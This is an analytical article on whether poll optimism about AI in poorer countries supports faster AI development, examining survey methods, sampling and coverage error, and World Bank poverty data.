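# Attitudes in low- and middle-income countries toward the pace and risks of AI

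## The argument from optimism in poorer countries

In international polls about AI, people in poorer countries tend to give more hopeful answers than people in rich ones. In a 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 80% of respondents in India said that products and services using AI bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States.

Opponents of slowing AI down can build a moral argument on that gap. If the people with the least welcome the technology, then a slowdown starts to look like something the comfortable would impose on the poor. Written out step by step, the argument has four premises:

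1. People in poorer countries are more optimistic about AI than people in rich countries.
2. The people who answer the polls include the worst-off, or can stand for them.
3. Optimism about AI amounts to support for developing it faster.
4. What people want shows what would serve them, or has authority in itself.

Therefore acceleration serves the worst-off, and calls to slow down go against them.

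"The worst-off" are the people with the lowest well-being in the world, which here mainly means people in extreme poverty, wherever they live. "Acceleration" means speeding up the development of more capable AI models, or declining to slow it.

Only premise 1 is a poll result, and it looks fairly solid. The Economics Observatory, a British economics website, analysed an earlier round of Ipsos polling and found that respondents expected more benefits than drawbacks in every country with a national income below about $36,000 a head. That is roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile, so "poorer" covers a wide range of incomes. The other premises need separate evidence. For example, the answer of a software engineer in Bangalore who likes ChatGPT counts towards premise 1. But it doesn't show what a landless labourer in Bihar thinks, which is the subject of premise 2, and the engineer may have no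 view on how soon OpenAI should train its next model, which is what premise 3 needs.

Premise 4 contains two ideas, which support different halves of the conclusion. The first is that people are good judges of their own interests, so their wishes are evidence about what would help them. If so, the polls may show that acceleration *serves* the worst-off. The second is that people's wishes deserve weight even when they are mistaken, just as a patient may refuse a treatment that would have worked. On that view, a slowdown *goes against* the worst-off even if it would have been good for them.

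As a strict deduction, the argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure of all four. A careful defender will therefore probably prefer a weaker version, in which optimism in poorer countries is one piece of evidence among others that acceleration would be good for the worst-off.

The weaker version also needs testing, though the bar is lower. The poll result supports the claim that acceleration serves the worst-off only if that result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The higher the ratio of these two probabilities, the stronger the support. If city-dwellers with smartphones would be just as optimistic about chatbots in a world where faster development hurt the rural poor, the ratio is one and the polls are not evidence for or against the claim. If the ratio is somewhat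 above one, the polls are weak evidence for it.

### Who makes the argument, and who makes the opposite one

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, is probably the best-known advocate of optimism from poorer countries. "Pessimism is a privilege for those who can afford to despair," she told the development magazine D+C in *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism*. She points to Afghan women whom the Taliban have shut out of school and public life, who talk to AI tools and study with them. Gay people in countries that criminalise homosexuality ask a chatbot whether their feelings are normal. Children whose parents cannot help with homework or pay for a tutor get some help from AI, and Arora thinks flawed help is better than none.

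In an essay for Imminent, a publication from a translation company's research centre, she draws on two decades of fieldwork, from Brazilian favelas to Indian classrooms, and reports "excitement, not fear". She calls the people she met rational optimists and says they see AI as a new tool for tackling long-standing problems such as corruption and unemployment.

This is a strong statement of premise 1, and it gives premise 4 some support, since Arora thinks these people know what they are doing. She is more specific about premise 2 than her slogan suggests. The hopeful young people in *The privilege of pessimism* (Arora, 2025) may be poor, but they are those who "have fast come online" thanks to cheap phones and data plans.

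Arora's argument also lacks premise 3. She argues against bans and for putting effort into better tools. In the same D+C interview, she wants protection for children and action on deepfakes, says the real problem is the concentration of power in very few hands, and denies that Silicon Valley is a role model. She does not call there for the leading laboratories to go faster. Someone could agree with all of this and still favour a slowdown at the frontier, so anyone who quotes Arora in support of acceleration has to supply premise 3 themselves.

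Critics charge that talk of helping the poor serves as cover for technology companies. In *AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development*, Iazzolino and Stremlau (2024) examined the movement to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. They concluded that Big Tech is using the movement in "attempting to advance AI-driven technosolutionism" in development policy and scholarship. Technosolutionism is the belief that social problems have technical fixes. Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, makes a similar complaint in an interview for the AI Now Institute's *AI for Good*. The institute summarizes her view as being that the "AI for good" framing "puts a shiny veneer on bad data, extractive and exploitative practices, and weak evidence".

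These critics and Arora disagree less than the slogans suggest, since all of them distrust the big American companies. The charge that companies cite the poor as cover is about motive, and it is a reason to examine who is citing the poor and what they stand to gain. But a company with a selfish reason for citing a poll may still be citing it correctly, so each premise has to be checked separately, whoever uses it.

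### The worst-off and the countries they live in

Poll results come by country, and poverty is a condition of people, so it helps to keep the two measures apart.

The World Bank sorts 218 economies into four groups by gross national income per person (roughly, the average annual income of a country's residents). For the year to June 2026, it counted a country as low-income at $1,135 or less, lower-middle-income up to $4,495, upper-middle-income up to $13,935 and high-income above that. "Low- and middle-income countries" are the first three groups. The World Bank adjusts the cut-offs for inflation every July.

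These averages can shift for odd reasons. Togo left the low-income group in July 2026. Its economy had grown, but according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), the deciding factor was a census that cut its estimated population by 11.7% and so raised its calculated income per person.

Extreme poverty means living on less than $3 per person per day. According to Mahler (2026) in *Extreme Poverty*, people below that line typically cannot meet basic needs such as food and shelter. The World Bank adopted the $3 line in June 2025 and, as Our World in Data notes, changed its income estimates in the same update, so older published poverty counts are not directly comparable. The line comes to $1,095 a year, which is close to the cut-off for a low-income country only by coincidence. The poverty line is in dollars adjusted for local prices, while the country cut-offs use smoothed exchange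 rates.

By this measure, 811 million people, or one in ten, are extremely poor in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The rate has not changed since 2019. Including the extremely poor, 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day.

Many of the 811 million do not live in the poorest countries. The World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade?* reports that low-income countries had about 9% of the world's population in 2023 and 44% of its extreme poor, a share that had nearly doubled in ten years. Most of the other 56% lived in middle-income countries. About half of the world's extreme poor live in eight countries, which Mahler lists as India, Nigeria, Pakistan, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Mozambique and Sudan. India, Nigeria and Pakistan are all lower-middle-income.

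India has a great many extremely poor people, but most Indians live above the extreme poverty line, and a pollster could interview a thousand of them without meeting anyone below it. Nearly three-quarters of the world's extremely poor people live in the countryside. Children under 15 make up 46% of the extremely poor, so even a perfect survey of extremely poor adults would leave out almost half of the people on whose behalf the argument is made.

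The $3 line is also only a rough guide to who is worst off. The World Bank measures household income or consumption per person, which its analysts note misses inequality within households. A woman in Kabul whose family has some money is not extremely poor by this measure, but she could easily be among the worst-off on any broad view of well-being. She is the sort of person Arora has in mind.

Prioritarianism offers one reason to give a tenth of humanity so much weight in a decision that affects everyone. It is the view in moral philosophy that a benefit of a given size matters more morally the worse off the recipient is. On a well-being scale from 0 to 100, raising someone from 10 to 11 would matter more than raising someone else from 80 to 81. This goes beyond the familiar point that $100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, because prioritarians give extra weight to the poor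 person even when the gain in well-being is the same.

Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, can supply an argument for speed that needs no polls. One might say that very poor people have less to lose if advanced AI turns out badly and more to gain if it turns out well, and that they lose more by waiting because they die younger on average. But the extra weight applies to harms as well, so a catastrophe that fell on the worst-off would count for more too. Which consideration wins depends on how likely and how bad the catastrophe is. That dispute is about what is in poor people's interest and could be resolved either way without asking them, whereas the argument from optimism relies on their support.

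### Online panels and probability surveys

How much support the argument can claim depends heavily on how the pollster found the respondents.

An online panel is a pool of internet users who have signed up to answer surveys. It is cheap and quick, and a company can use one to ask people in twenty countries the same questions in the same two weeks, but it excludes people who are offline. In a probability survey, the pollster chooses people at random from the whole population, for instance from a list of addresses, so nearly everyone has a known chance of being asked.

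In autumn 2025, Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries for Google. In twenty of the countries, including India and Nigeria, it found respondents through online panels and river sampling, which recruits people through links and advertisements while they are browsing. In the United States it used KnowledgePanel, whose members also answer online but are recruited by inviting people who live at randomly drawn addresses. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that used KnowledgePanel for its own poll of 2,021 American adults, explains that random recruitment reduces self-selection, the tendency of people with a particular interest or a lot of spare time to volunteer.

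The United States, the richest large country in the survey, understandably got the more careful sample, since KnowledgePanel exists there. But this makes comparisons between Americans and Nigerians less reliable, even though both groups answered matching questions. None of the 21 countries was low-income.

The word "random" can mislead here because a random sample represents only the pool it is drawn from. Ipsos no doubt drew its respondents outside the United States at random from its panels, as it says, but a farmer in northern Nigeria with no internet connection had no chance of being selected.

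### Frontier development and diffusion

Premise 3, the step from liking AI to wanting it developed faster, conflates frontier development with diffusion, and the two can happen at different speeds. Frontier development is the building of more capable models by the leading laboratories. Diffusion is the spread of existing AI tools to people, firms and governments that do not yet use them. For example, a nurse in Malawi can get a working translation app in a year when no laboratory releases a new model.

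Development economists who write about AI mostly focus on its diffusion. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* says that developing economies stand to gain most by adapting cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs, and much less by building frontier models. Grigorian reaches a similar view from a public finance perspective in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*. He argues that heavily indebted governments have little room for expensive AI industrial policy but can still make it easier for businesses to adopt the technology.

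A World Bank report published in August 2026 said that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade "what might otherwise take a century". According to *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, this depended on governments rapidly closing gaps in power, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. All four are bottlenecks in diffusion rather than in AI capability, since a better model does not, for example, bring electricity to a village.

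Defenders of acceleration can fairly reply that the tools now spreading through poorer countries came out of frontier development a few years ago. The Afghan women Arora describes are using Claude and DeepSeek, which are made by companies at or near the frontier. If frontier development slows today, the free chatbots of 2030 may be worse than they could have been, and part of that loss would fall on poor people. But the size of the loss depends on how much people without reliable power or a connection would gain from better models, and a respondent in Delhi who says that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks has not been asked to estimate that.

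## What online polls find in richer and poorer countries

The figures of 80% for India and 38% for the United States come from the AI Monitor, an annual Ipsos survey that began in 2022. For the 2026 round, Ipsos questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April. Respondents say whether they agree with each of several statements about "products and services using artificial intelligence". The three statements that matter most for the argument from optimism are that these products have more benefits than drawbacks, that they make the respondent excited, and that they make the respondent nervous.

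### Excitement and nervousness

Excitement and nervousness about AI can both be common in the same country. In 2026, 79% of Indian respondents said that AI products excite them and 63% said that AI products make them nervous. Those figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports a similar overlap across the survey as a whole, with almost equal numbers of people excited and nervous, and in many cases the same people feeling both.

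Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that 38% of Britons thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, 29% were excited and 62% were nervous. Indian respondents were more hopeful about AI than British ones, with excitement 50 percentage points higher, but the two groups were about equally nervous. Both were well above the 32-country average of 50% for nervousness.

Some countries combine high excitement with lower nervousness. The opinion chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI data from Stanford University's HAI institute, uses the 2025 round of the AI Monitor. In that round, China and Indonesia had the highest excitement of any country surveyed, and fewer than half of respondents in each were nervous. More than 80% of respondents in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to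 five years.

General enthusiasm doesn't always come with high hopes for particular benefits. In the same round, India was well above average on excitement but slightly below average on expecting AI to save time. Worldwide, 56% of respondents expected AI to reduce the time it takes them to get things done, and in China 78% did. In its release on the Indian results, Ipsos (2025) put the figure for India at 51% and reported that about half of respondents there expected AI to improve their health or the country's economy.

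### The rise to 2025 and the dip in 2026

Stanford HAI reports that the average share of respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 52% in 2022 to 54% in 2023, 55% in 2024 and 59% in 2025. The share who felt nervous about AI jumped from 39% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed near that level since. The list of countries changed from year to year, so small changes in these averages may reflect which countries were surveyed.

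Some of the largest gains in positive views of AI came in rich, sceptical countries. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, compared with 9 in China and 5 in Britain. Germany and France were still far below China in 2025, though the gap had narrowed slightly.

The 59% for 2025 may be a little high. The average for 28 countries in Ipsos's own tables is about 56%. Stanford HAI included Chinese data that Ipsos may not have published, but this can explain only part of the difference, since adding China at 85% raises the average by one point.

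In 2026 the rise seems to have stopped. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 2025 in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years. This is weak evidence of a general decline, because if each country's figure were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, at least 17 of the 28 would fall about one time in six. The decline is clearer in Britain, where excitement dropped by 8 points in a year and the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026.

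India's trend is the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness there rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest increase in any country, while excitement rose by 2. In 2025, 65% of Indian respondents were excited and 66% were nervous. A year later the figures were 79% and 63%, which looks like a surge of enthusiasm.

But Ipsos had changed how it interviewed Indians. In 2025 it interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face, according to the technical note reprinted in Agency Reporter's *Trust and transparency emerge key cornerstones of AI usage among Indians* (2025). In 2026 it used online interviews. Some Indians may have become more excited, but the change in method could also account for much of the 14-point rise, because people who join online panels are likely to be more comfortable with technology than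 people interviewed face to face. Even the face-to-face sample covered only towns and cities.

### When respondents have to choose

Respondents to the AI Monitor can say they are both excited and nervous. In its 2025 survey for Google, which covered 21 countries, Ipsos instead asked respondents to choose one of four descriptions of their attitude: excited about the possibilities of AI, mostly excited but somewhat concerned about the risks, mostly concerned but somewhat excited, or concerned.

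The table adds together the two excited answers, and likewise the two concerned answers, for twelve of the countries. It also gives the shares of respondents who said they had used an AI tool in the past twelve months and who trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to give accurate information. All figures come from Ipsos's published country tables, and the income groups are the World Bank's for the year to June 2026.

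| Country | Income group | More excited | More concerned | Used AI in past year | Trust its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | 80% | 20% | 88% | 94% |
| United Arab Emirates | High | 71% | 29% | 84% | 87% |
| India | Lower-middle | 69% | 31% | 86% | 86% |
| Mexico | Upper-middle | 69% | 32% | 67% | 70% |
| South Africa | Upper-middle | 65% | 36% | 72% | 78% |
| South Korea | High | 65% | 34% | 72% | 79% |
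| Brazil | Upper-middle | 61% | 38% | 71% | 79% |
| Singapore | High | 56% | 43% | 72% | 77% |
| Germany | High | 47% | 53% | 56% | 47% |
| Britain | High | 45% | 55% | 62% | 50% |
| Canada | High | 34% | 65% | 60% | 38% |
| United States | High | 33% | 66% | 54% | 41% |

Indians are still more positive than Britons, but by 24 points, about half the gap in excitement in the AI Monitor. The comparison is rough because the two surveys were some months apart. Even so, the gap between a poorer and a richer country clearly depends a lot on the question. It is large for excitement and almost zero for nervousness.

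Mixed feelings were common in every country. The share of respondents who chose one of the two middle answers ranged from 58% in Brazil and Canada to 74% in South Korea and Singapore. It was almost the same in Nigeria (59%), India (60%), the United States (61%) and Britain (63%), but these four countries differed in which middle answer was more common and in how many people chose each of the outer answers. Only 5% of Nigerian respondents were simply concerned, compared with 32% of Americans.

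Ipsos also asked what effect AI is having now on various parts of life. In Nigeria, 78% of respondents saw a major positive impact on "the way we learn", compared with 44% in India and Brazil, 27% in Britain and 19% in the United States. For the way "we identify and treat diseases", the figures were 55% in Nigeria and 18% in the United States. AI has probably not already transformed medical care for more than half of Nigerians, but "we" is vague, and respondents may well have been thinking about medicine in general rather than their own care.

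Americans were also much more likely than Nigerians to have no view. On the question about diseases, 29% of Americans answered "don't know", compared with 7% of Nigerians. In addition, 18% of Americans said they knew nothing at all about AI tools, compared with 5% of Nigerians. Random recruitment in the United States may explain part of these differences.

Small differences in the table mean little. Ipsos gives each country sample a credibility interval of about 5 points either way, after allowing for weighting. It uses this measure because an ordinary margin of error applies only to probability surveys. Mexico and India are therefore indistinguishable, as are South Africa and South Korea. The difference between Nigeria and the United States is far too large for this uncertainty to explain. However, the interval does not include the error from leaving out people who are offline.

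### The Melbourne and Riyadh surveys

The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG ran a larger survey, focused on trust in AI, between November 2024 and January 2025, with 48,340 respondents in 47 countries. More than half of people worldwide were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

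Respondents in India were again very positive about AI. According to the Indian summary of the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 76% were willing to trust AI, 94% expected it to bring a range of benefits, and only 22% thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies were more trusting of AI and more positive about it than people in advanced economies, even after the researchers controlled for age and education. These controls matter because respondents to online surveys in poorer countries may be younger and better educated than the population, which could by itself make them look keen on AI.

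This strengthens premise 1 for the kinds of people who answer online surveys. It can't show what people offline think, because the controls adjust only for age and education, and a graduate who has joined an online panel may differ in other ways from one who hasn't. "Emerging economies" is also a loose category. The six countries that showed the pattern most strongly were China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the World Bank classes the last two as high-income.

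The Future Investment Initiative (FII) Institute, a Saudi foundation, ran the survey with the most respondents. Working with Ipsos, it surveyed 61,316 people online in 32 countries in August and September 2025. Ipsos set quotas for gender, age, occupation, region, and urban or rural residence. The institute's *FII PRIORITY Compass* (2025) divides the countries into a Global North of 13 and a Global South of 19, which includes Saudi Arabia.

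In the Global South, 71% of respondents said AI had a positive impact on their everyday life, compared with 47% in the North. Respondents in the South were also more willing to trust AI to diagnose them (47% against 34%) and to advise them on their savings (60% against 33%). But respondents in both regions were equally likely to call AI tools a threat to society (54% overall). As with the AI Monitor's question on nervousness, the difference between richer and poorer countries disappears on this question about the downsides of AI.

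In the FII survey, respondents in the South were also more positive than those in the North on questions that weren't about AI, by similar or larger margins. The difference on AI's everyday impact was 24 points. In the South, 58% said their country was heading in the right direction, compared with 35% in the North, a difference of 23 points. The difference on the direction of the world was 31 points.

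The African technology publication TechCabal covered the survey under the headline *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* and reported that 92% of Nigerians and Ghanaians say AI matters in their daily lives. That figure is the share of respondents in each country who called AI tools important, not the share who were optimistic about them. FII Institute lists Ghana among 13 countries whose samples are not nationally representative because they lean towards urban, educated and affluent people. Nigeria, Egypt and Ivory Coast are not on the list, although their respondents also had to be online.

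The broadly similar results of these four large surveys are weaker confirmation than they appear, because Ipsos conducted or helped to conduct three of them. Every sponsor has some interest in the subject: Google sells AI, KPMG advises companies on adopting it, and the FII Institute, which counts AI among its main areas of work, uses its survey to frame discussions at an investment conference. These interests are more likely to affect the choice of questions, and they give no reason to think that anyone altered the numbers. The bigger weakness of all four surveys is their use of online samples in poorer countries.

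### How closely optimism follows income

The best-known chart of the relation comes from the Economics Observatory, which plotted Ipsos's figures on benefits and drawbacks against national income per person. Besides the pattern below $36,000, the chart also shows that the most cautious countries were all rich, including the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Singapore was the exception, a rich country that was strongly optimistic. The chart used data from the 2025 edition of the AI Index, so it predates the last two rounds of the AI Monitor.

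The Economics Observatory describes a separate study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries that found a similar pattern. Workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's effect on the economy.

The survey for Google shows the same pattern. The share of respondents who were more excited averaged about 49% across the 15 countries in the World Bank's high-income group, 63% across the four upper-middle-income countries and 75% across the lower-middle-income countries, though that last group includes only India and Nigeria.

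But answers vary widely within each group. Among the high-income countries, the share ranges from 33% in the United States to 71% in the United Arab Emirates. That 38-point spread is wider than the difference between the averages of the richest and poorest groups. South Koreans were about as excited as South Africans. In the 2026 AI Monitor, South Korea and Singapore were again among the more optimistic countries, while Brazil, which is much poorer than either, was close to the average.

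Region and language seem to matter as well as income. Ipsos finds that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. It groups Britain, the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand together as anxious English-speaking countries. Neither grouping is perfect. In the survey for Google, for example, only 44% of Japanese respondents were more excited than concerned, slightly below Britain.

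The rankings of rich countries also change with the survey, so a single ranking is a poor guide to how a country feels about AI. The Economics Observatory places Switzerland among the most cautious countries, while Melbourne Business School lists it with Norway, Singapore, Israel and Latvia as advanced economies with comparatively high adoption and trust. Perhaps the Swiss use AI readily but doubt that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

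In the Melbourne survey, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. But Stanford HAI points out that in data on whole populations, AI adoption rises strongly with national income per person.

Both can be true if the online respondents in poorer countries are unusual for their countries. The table above suggests they are, since 88% of the Nigerian respondents had used an AI tool in the past year, against 54% of the Americans. Comparing the two countries therefore largely means comparing Nigerian AI users with Americans in general. If using AI makes people like it, or if people who like it are more likely to use it, then part of the gap in optimism comes from this difference in who answered.

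### No low-income countries

The four surveys cover countries with most of the world's population, but none includes a low-income country. Their coverage of lower-middle-income countries is uneven.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Countries | Lower-middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Monitor | Mar–Apr 2026 | 23,532 | 32 | India |
| Google and Ipsos | Sep–Oct 2025 | about 21,000 | 21 | India, Nigeria |
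| Melbourne and KPMG | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 48,340 | 47 | Egypt, India, Nigeria |
| FII Institute | Aug–Sep 2025 | 61,316 | 32 | Egypt, Ghana, India, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Senegal, Vietnam |

The last column uses the World Bank's income groups for the year to June 2026. The World Bank has since moved Vietnam to the upper-middle-income group, which lowers the FII survey's count to eight.

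FII Institute says it surveyed none of the "least developed countries", a United Nations category that overlaps with the low-income group, because their internet coverage is very low. However, it did survey Senegal, which is on the UN's list. The other surveys face the same obstacle of low internet coverage.

The poorer countries in the AI Monitor are India and a group of upper-middle-income countries such as China, Indonesia, Thailand, Peru, South Africa and Brazil. The FII survey has by far the best coverage of poorer countries, including five in sub-Saharan Africa besides South Africa. But of the eight countries where half of the world's extremely poor people live, these surveys include only India and Nigeria.

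## Which people the polls leave out

Ipsos states in the method note for its AI Monitor that respondents in India, Indonesia, South Africa, Peru and several other countries are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the general population. It advises readers to treat these respondents' answers as the views of the more "connected" part of each country's population.

Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 Indians online, whom it calls "affluent online consumers". All were from NCCS A, the top class in a system that market researchers use to sort Indian households by the main earner's education and the number of goods the household owns, such as a ceiling fan, a refrigerator or a car. The finding that 80% of Indian respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI therefore reflects the views of people in the country's better-off households.

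The headline of Ipsos' *On World Environment Day, 71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026) refers to "Indians". Readers could easily miss the caveat near the end of the release, where the chief executive of Ipsos India explains that the views are those of a higher socio-economic class and are more urban.

The Indian survey switched from mostly face-to-face interviews in 2025 to this online sample in 2026, which gives a rough idea of how much the sample matters. Other figures jumped along with excitement. Between Ipsos (2025) and the 2026 round, the share of Indian respondents who said they had a good understanding of AI rose from 67% to 82%, the share who knew which products used it rose from 65% to 81%, and the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 67% to 80%. Richer, online respondents would raise all of these figures at once, and they probably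 explain much of the increase.

### The World Risk Poll of 2021

Pollsters can reach people who are offline by phoning them or knocking on their doors, though this costs more. Gallup, an American polling company, did this for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) reports the views of 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories, including low-income countries.

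The poll predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so its results can't show what Kenyans or Indians think of AI today. They are still useful because people with and without internet access answered the same question.

That question had unusual wording. Interviewers described AI as "machines or robots" that can think and decide for themselves, then asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. People who had never heard of AI had only that description to judge by, and a robot that makes its own decisions sounds more alarming than a chatbot that helps with homework. The wording may have led more people to answer "harm", especially in places where few knew the term.

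Worldwide, 39% of respondents said "mostly help" and 28% said "mostly harm". Another 22% said they had no opinion and 8% did not know or refused to answer. The table gives the results for ten of the fifteen regions.

| Region | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Neither, no opinion or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57% | 13% | 30% |
| Northern and Western Europe | 48% | 27% | 25% |
| Northern America | 33% | 34% | 33% |
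| Southeastern Asia | 33% | 27% | 40% |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% | 33% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| Central and Western Africa | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Southern Africa | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Northern Africa | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% | 27% |

Respondents in low-income regions were the most wary. Eastern Africa was the only region where more than half expected AI to mostly do harm. The share was 62% in Tanzania and 57% in both Kenya and Uganda. No more than 25% in any of the three countries expected it to mostly help.

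But wariness only partly followed income. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 35% of people in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income countries said "mostly harm", as did 34% in the United States. People in Eastern Africa were unusually worried, even for a poor region, and much of the world's optimism came from East Asia and northern Europe.

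In 2021, people in the poorest regions were no more hopeful about AI than Americans, so premise 1 of the argument from optimism did not hold there. In three of the four African regions, people were clearly less hopeful. Opinion may have shifted a great deal since then. The wording may also have affected the answers, although respondents in every country heard the same description.

### A worked example of coverage error

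Coverage error is the error that arises when part of the population has no chance of entering the sample. Its size depends on two things, namely how many people the survey misses and how much their views differ from everyone else's:

error = (share offline) × (online figure − offline figure)

In the World Risk Poll, 44% of people with internet access said AI would mostly help, compared with 28% of people without it. In low-income countries, 22% of people had used the internet in the past 30 days. If all three figures held in a single country, an online poll with a perfectly representative sample of internet users would find that 44% expected AI to mostly help. The true figure for the whole country would be 0.22 × 44 + 0.78 × 28, or about 32%, so the poll would be 12 points too high.

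The online poll would also understate worry. Worldwide, 26% of people with internet access and 32% of those without it said "mostly harm". In the imaginary country, "help" would lead "harm" by 18 points in the online poll, but the two would be almost level in the whole population.

The same sum for other groups of countries gives smaller errors, because more people there are online.

| Country group | Used the internet in past 30 days, 2021 | Online poll would report | True figure would be | Error |
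|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 22% | 44% | 32% | 12 points |
| Lower-middle-income | 41% | 44% | 35% | 9 points |
| Upper-middle-income | 76% | 44% | 40% | 4 points |

The online polls would show three equally hopeful groups of countries, when the poorest group would actually be about 9 points less hopeful than the upper-middle-income group. If people who are online are more optimistic than people who are offline, online polls overstate optimism in every country, and most of all in poor ones. That could create an apparent gap in optimism between poor and rich countries, or widen a real one.

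These numbers are only an illustration. The 44% and 28% are world averages, and having internet access isn't quite the same as having used the internet in the past month. Internet use has also grown since 2021, which would shrink the error if the 16-point difference had stayed the same. But that difference may have changed, since many people online have now used a chatbot and most people offline have not.

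An online poll is very weak evidence of national opinion in a country where many people are offline, unless one assumes something about their views. Suppose half of a country's adults are online and 80% of those online welcome AI. The national figure would be 40% if none of the offline adults welcomed AI, and 90% if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the online poll can't rule them out.

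Pollsters often try to correct for the people they miss by weighting. If a sample has too few people with little schooling, the answers of those it does include count for more. This works only if people with little schooling have the same views online and offline, and in 2021 they did not. Among all people with primary education or less, 34% said AI would mostly help, compared with 43% of those with internet access. Weighting by education would therefore have left part of the error in place.

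Online polls could reach hardly anyone in some groups. In Southern Asia, only one in ten women with no more than a primary education had been online in the past month. An online poll would have had to weight up the answers of that tenth to represent the rest.

Telephone surveys reach people who have a basic handset but no internet connection, though they miss people with no phone. According to the *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the polling company GeoPoll interviewed about 1,000 people per country, mostly by telephone, and used web surveys in Germany and the United States.

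### Pew's 2025 survey

Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, has more recent data from random samples. For *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. Interviewers met people in person in ten countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. They telephoned people in thirteen others, all high-income. In Australia and the United States, respondents came from panels that pollsters had recruited at random.

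Pew first asked how much people had heard or read about AI. The share who said "a lot" tended to be higher in countries with higher income per person (the correlation was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect straight-line increase). In Kenya, 12% had heard a lot and 49% had heard nothing at all, compared with 47% and 5% in the United States.

In India, 46% had heard at least a little about AI, 35% had heard nothing, and 19% did not answer. But in Ipsos's online survey for Google that autumn, 86% of Indian respondents said they had used an AI tool in the past year. AI use in India must have grown between the two surveys, but it is hard to believe that it grew enough in about six months to explain the gap, so the two pollsters must have questioned very different groups of Indians.

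Pew then asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. "More excited" was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries. Across those countries, a median of 16% were more excited, 34% were more concerned and 42% were equally both. The excited outnumbered the concerned only in Israel and South Korea, both high-income countries.

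However, Pew found that 19% of adults in India and 24% in Nigeria were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% in the United States. Many Indians and Nigerians gave no answer, but that can't account for the gap between these poorer countries and the United States. If everyone who gave no answer were counted as more concerned, the figure would be 45% in India and 44% in Nigeria. Concern among Americans has since risen slightly. In June 2026, Pew found that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited.

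The gap in excitement is much smaller. In 2025, 16% of Indians and 20% of Nigerians were more excited than concerned, compared with 10% of Americans. The United States is also an extreme case for comparison. The share who were more concerned was 32% in Indonesia, 31% in Kenya and 30% in South Africa, about the same as in Sweden (31%), Germany (29%) and Japan (28%). In Brazil it was 48%, almost the American level. Pew's results therefore support the claim that Indians and Nigerians worry less about AI than Americans do, but they give much weaker support to the general claim that people in poorer countries are more optimistic.

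Pew's results also help to test the online polls. Its figures can't be compared directly with those from Ipsos's survey for Google, because Pew let people answer "equally" and Ipsos made them lean one way. The last column of the table shows what share of the people who told Pew "equally" or gave no answer would have had to lean towards excitement, if made to choose, for Pew's figure to match Ipsos's.

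| Country | More excited, Ipsos | More excited, Pew | Equally both or no answer, Pew | Share of these who would have to lean towards excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 34% | 9% | 46% | 54% |
| Germany | 47% | 17% | 54% | 56% |
| United States | 33% | 10% | 39% | 59% |
| Britain | 45% | 13% | 48% | 67% |
| South Korea | 65% | 22% | 62% | 69% |
| India | 69% | 16% | 65% | 82% |
| South Africa | 65% | 18% | 52% | 90% |
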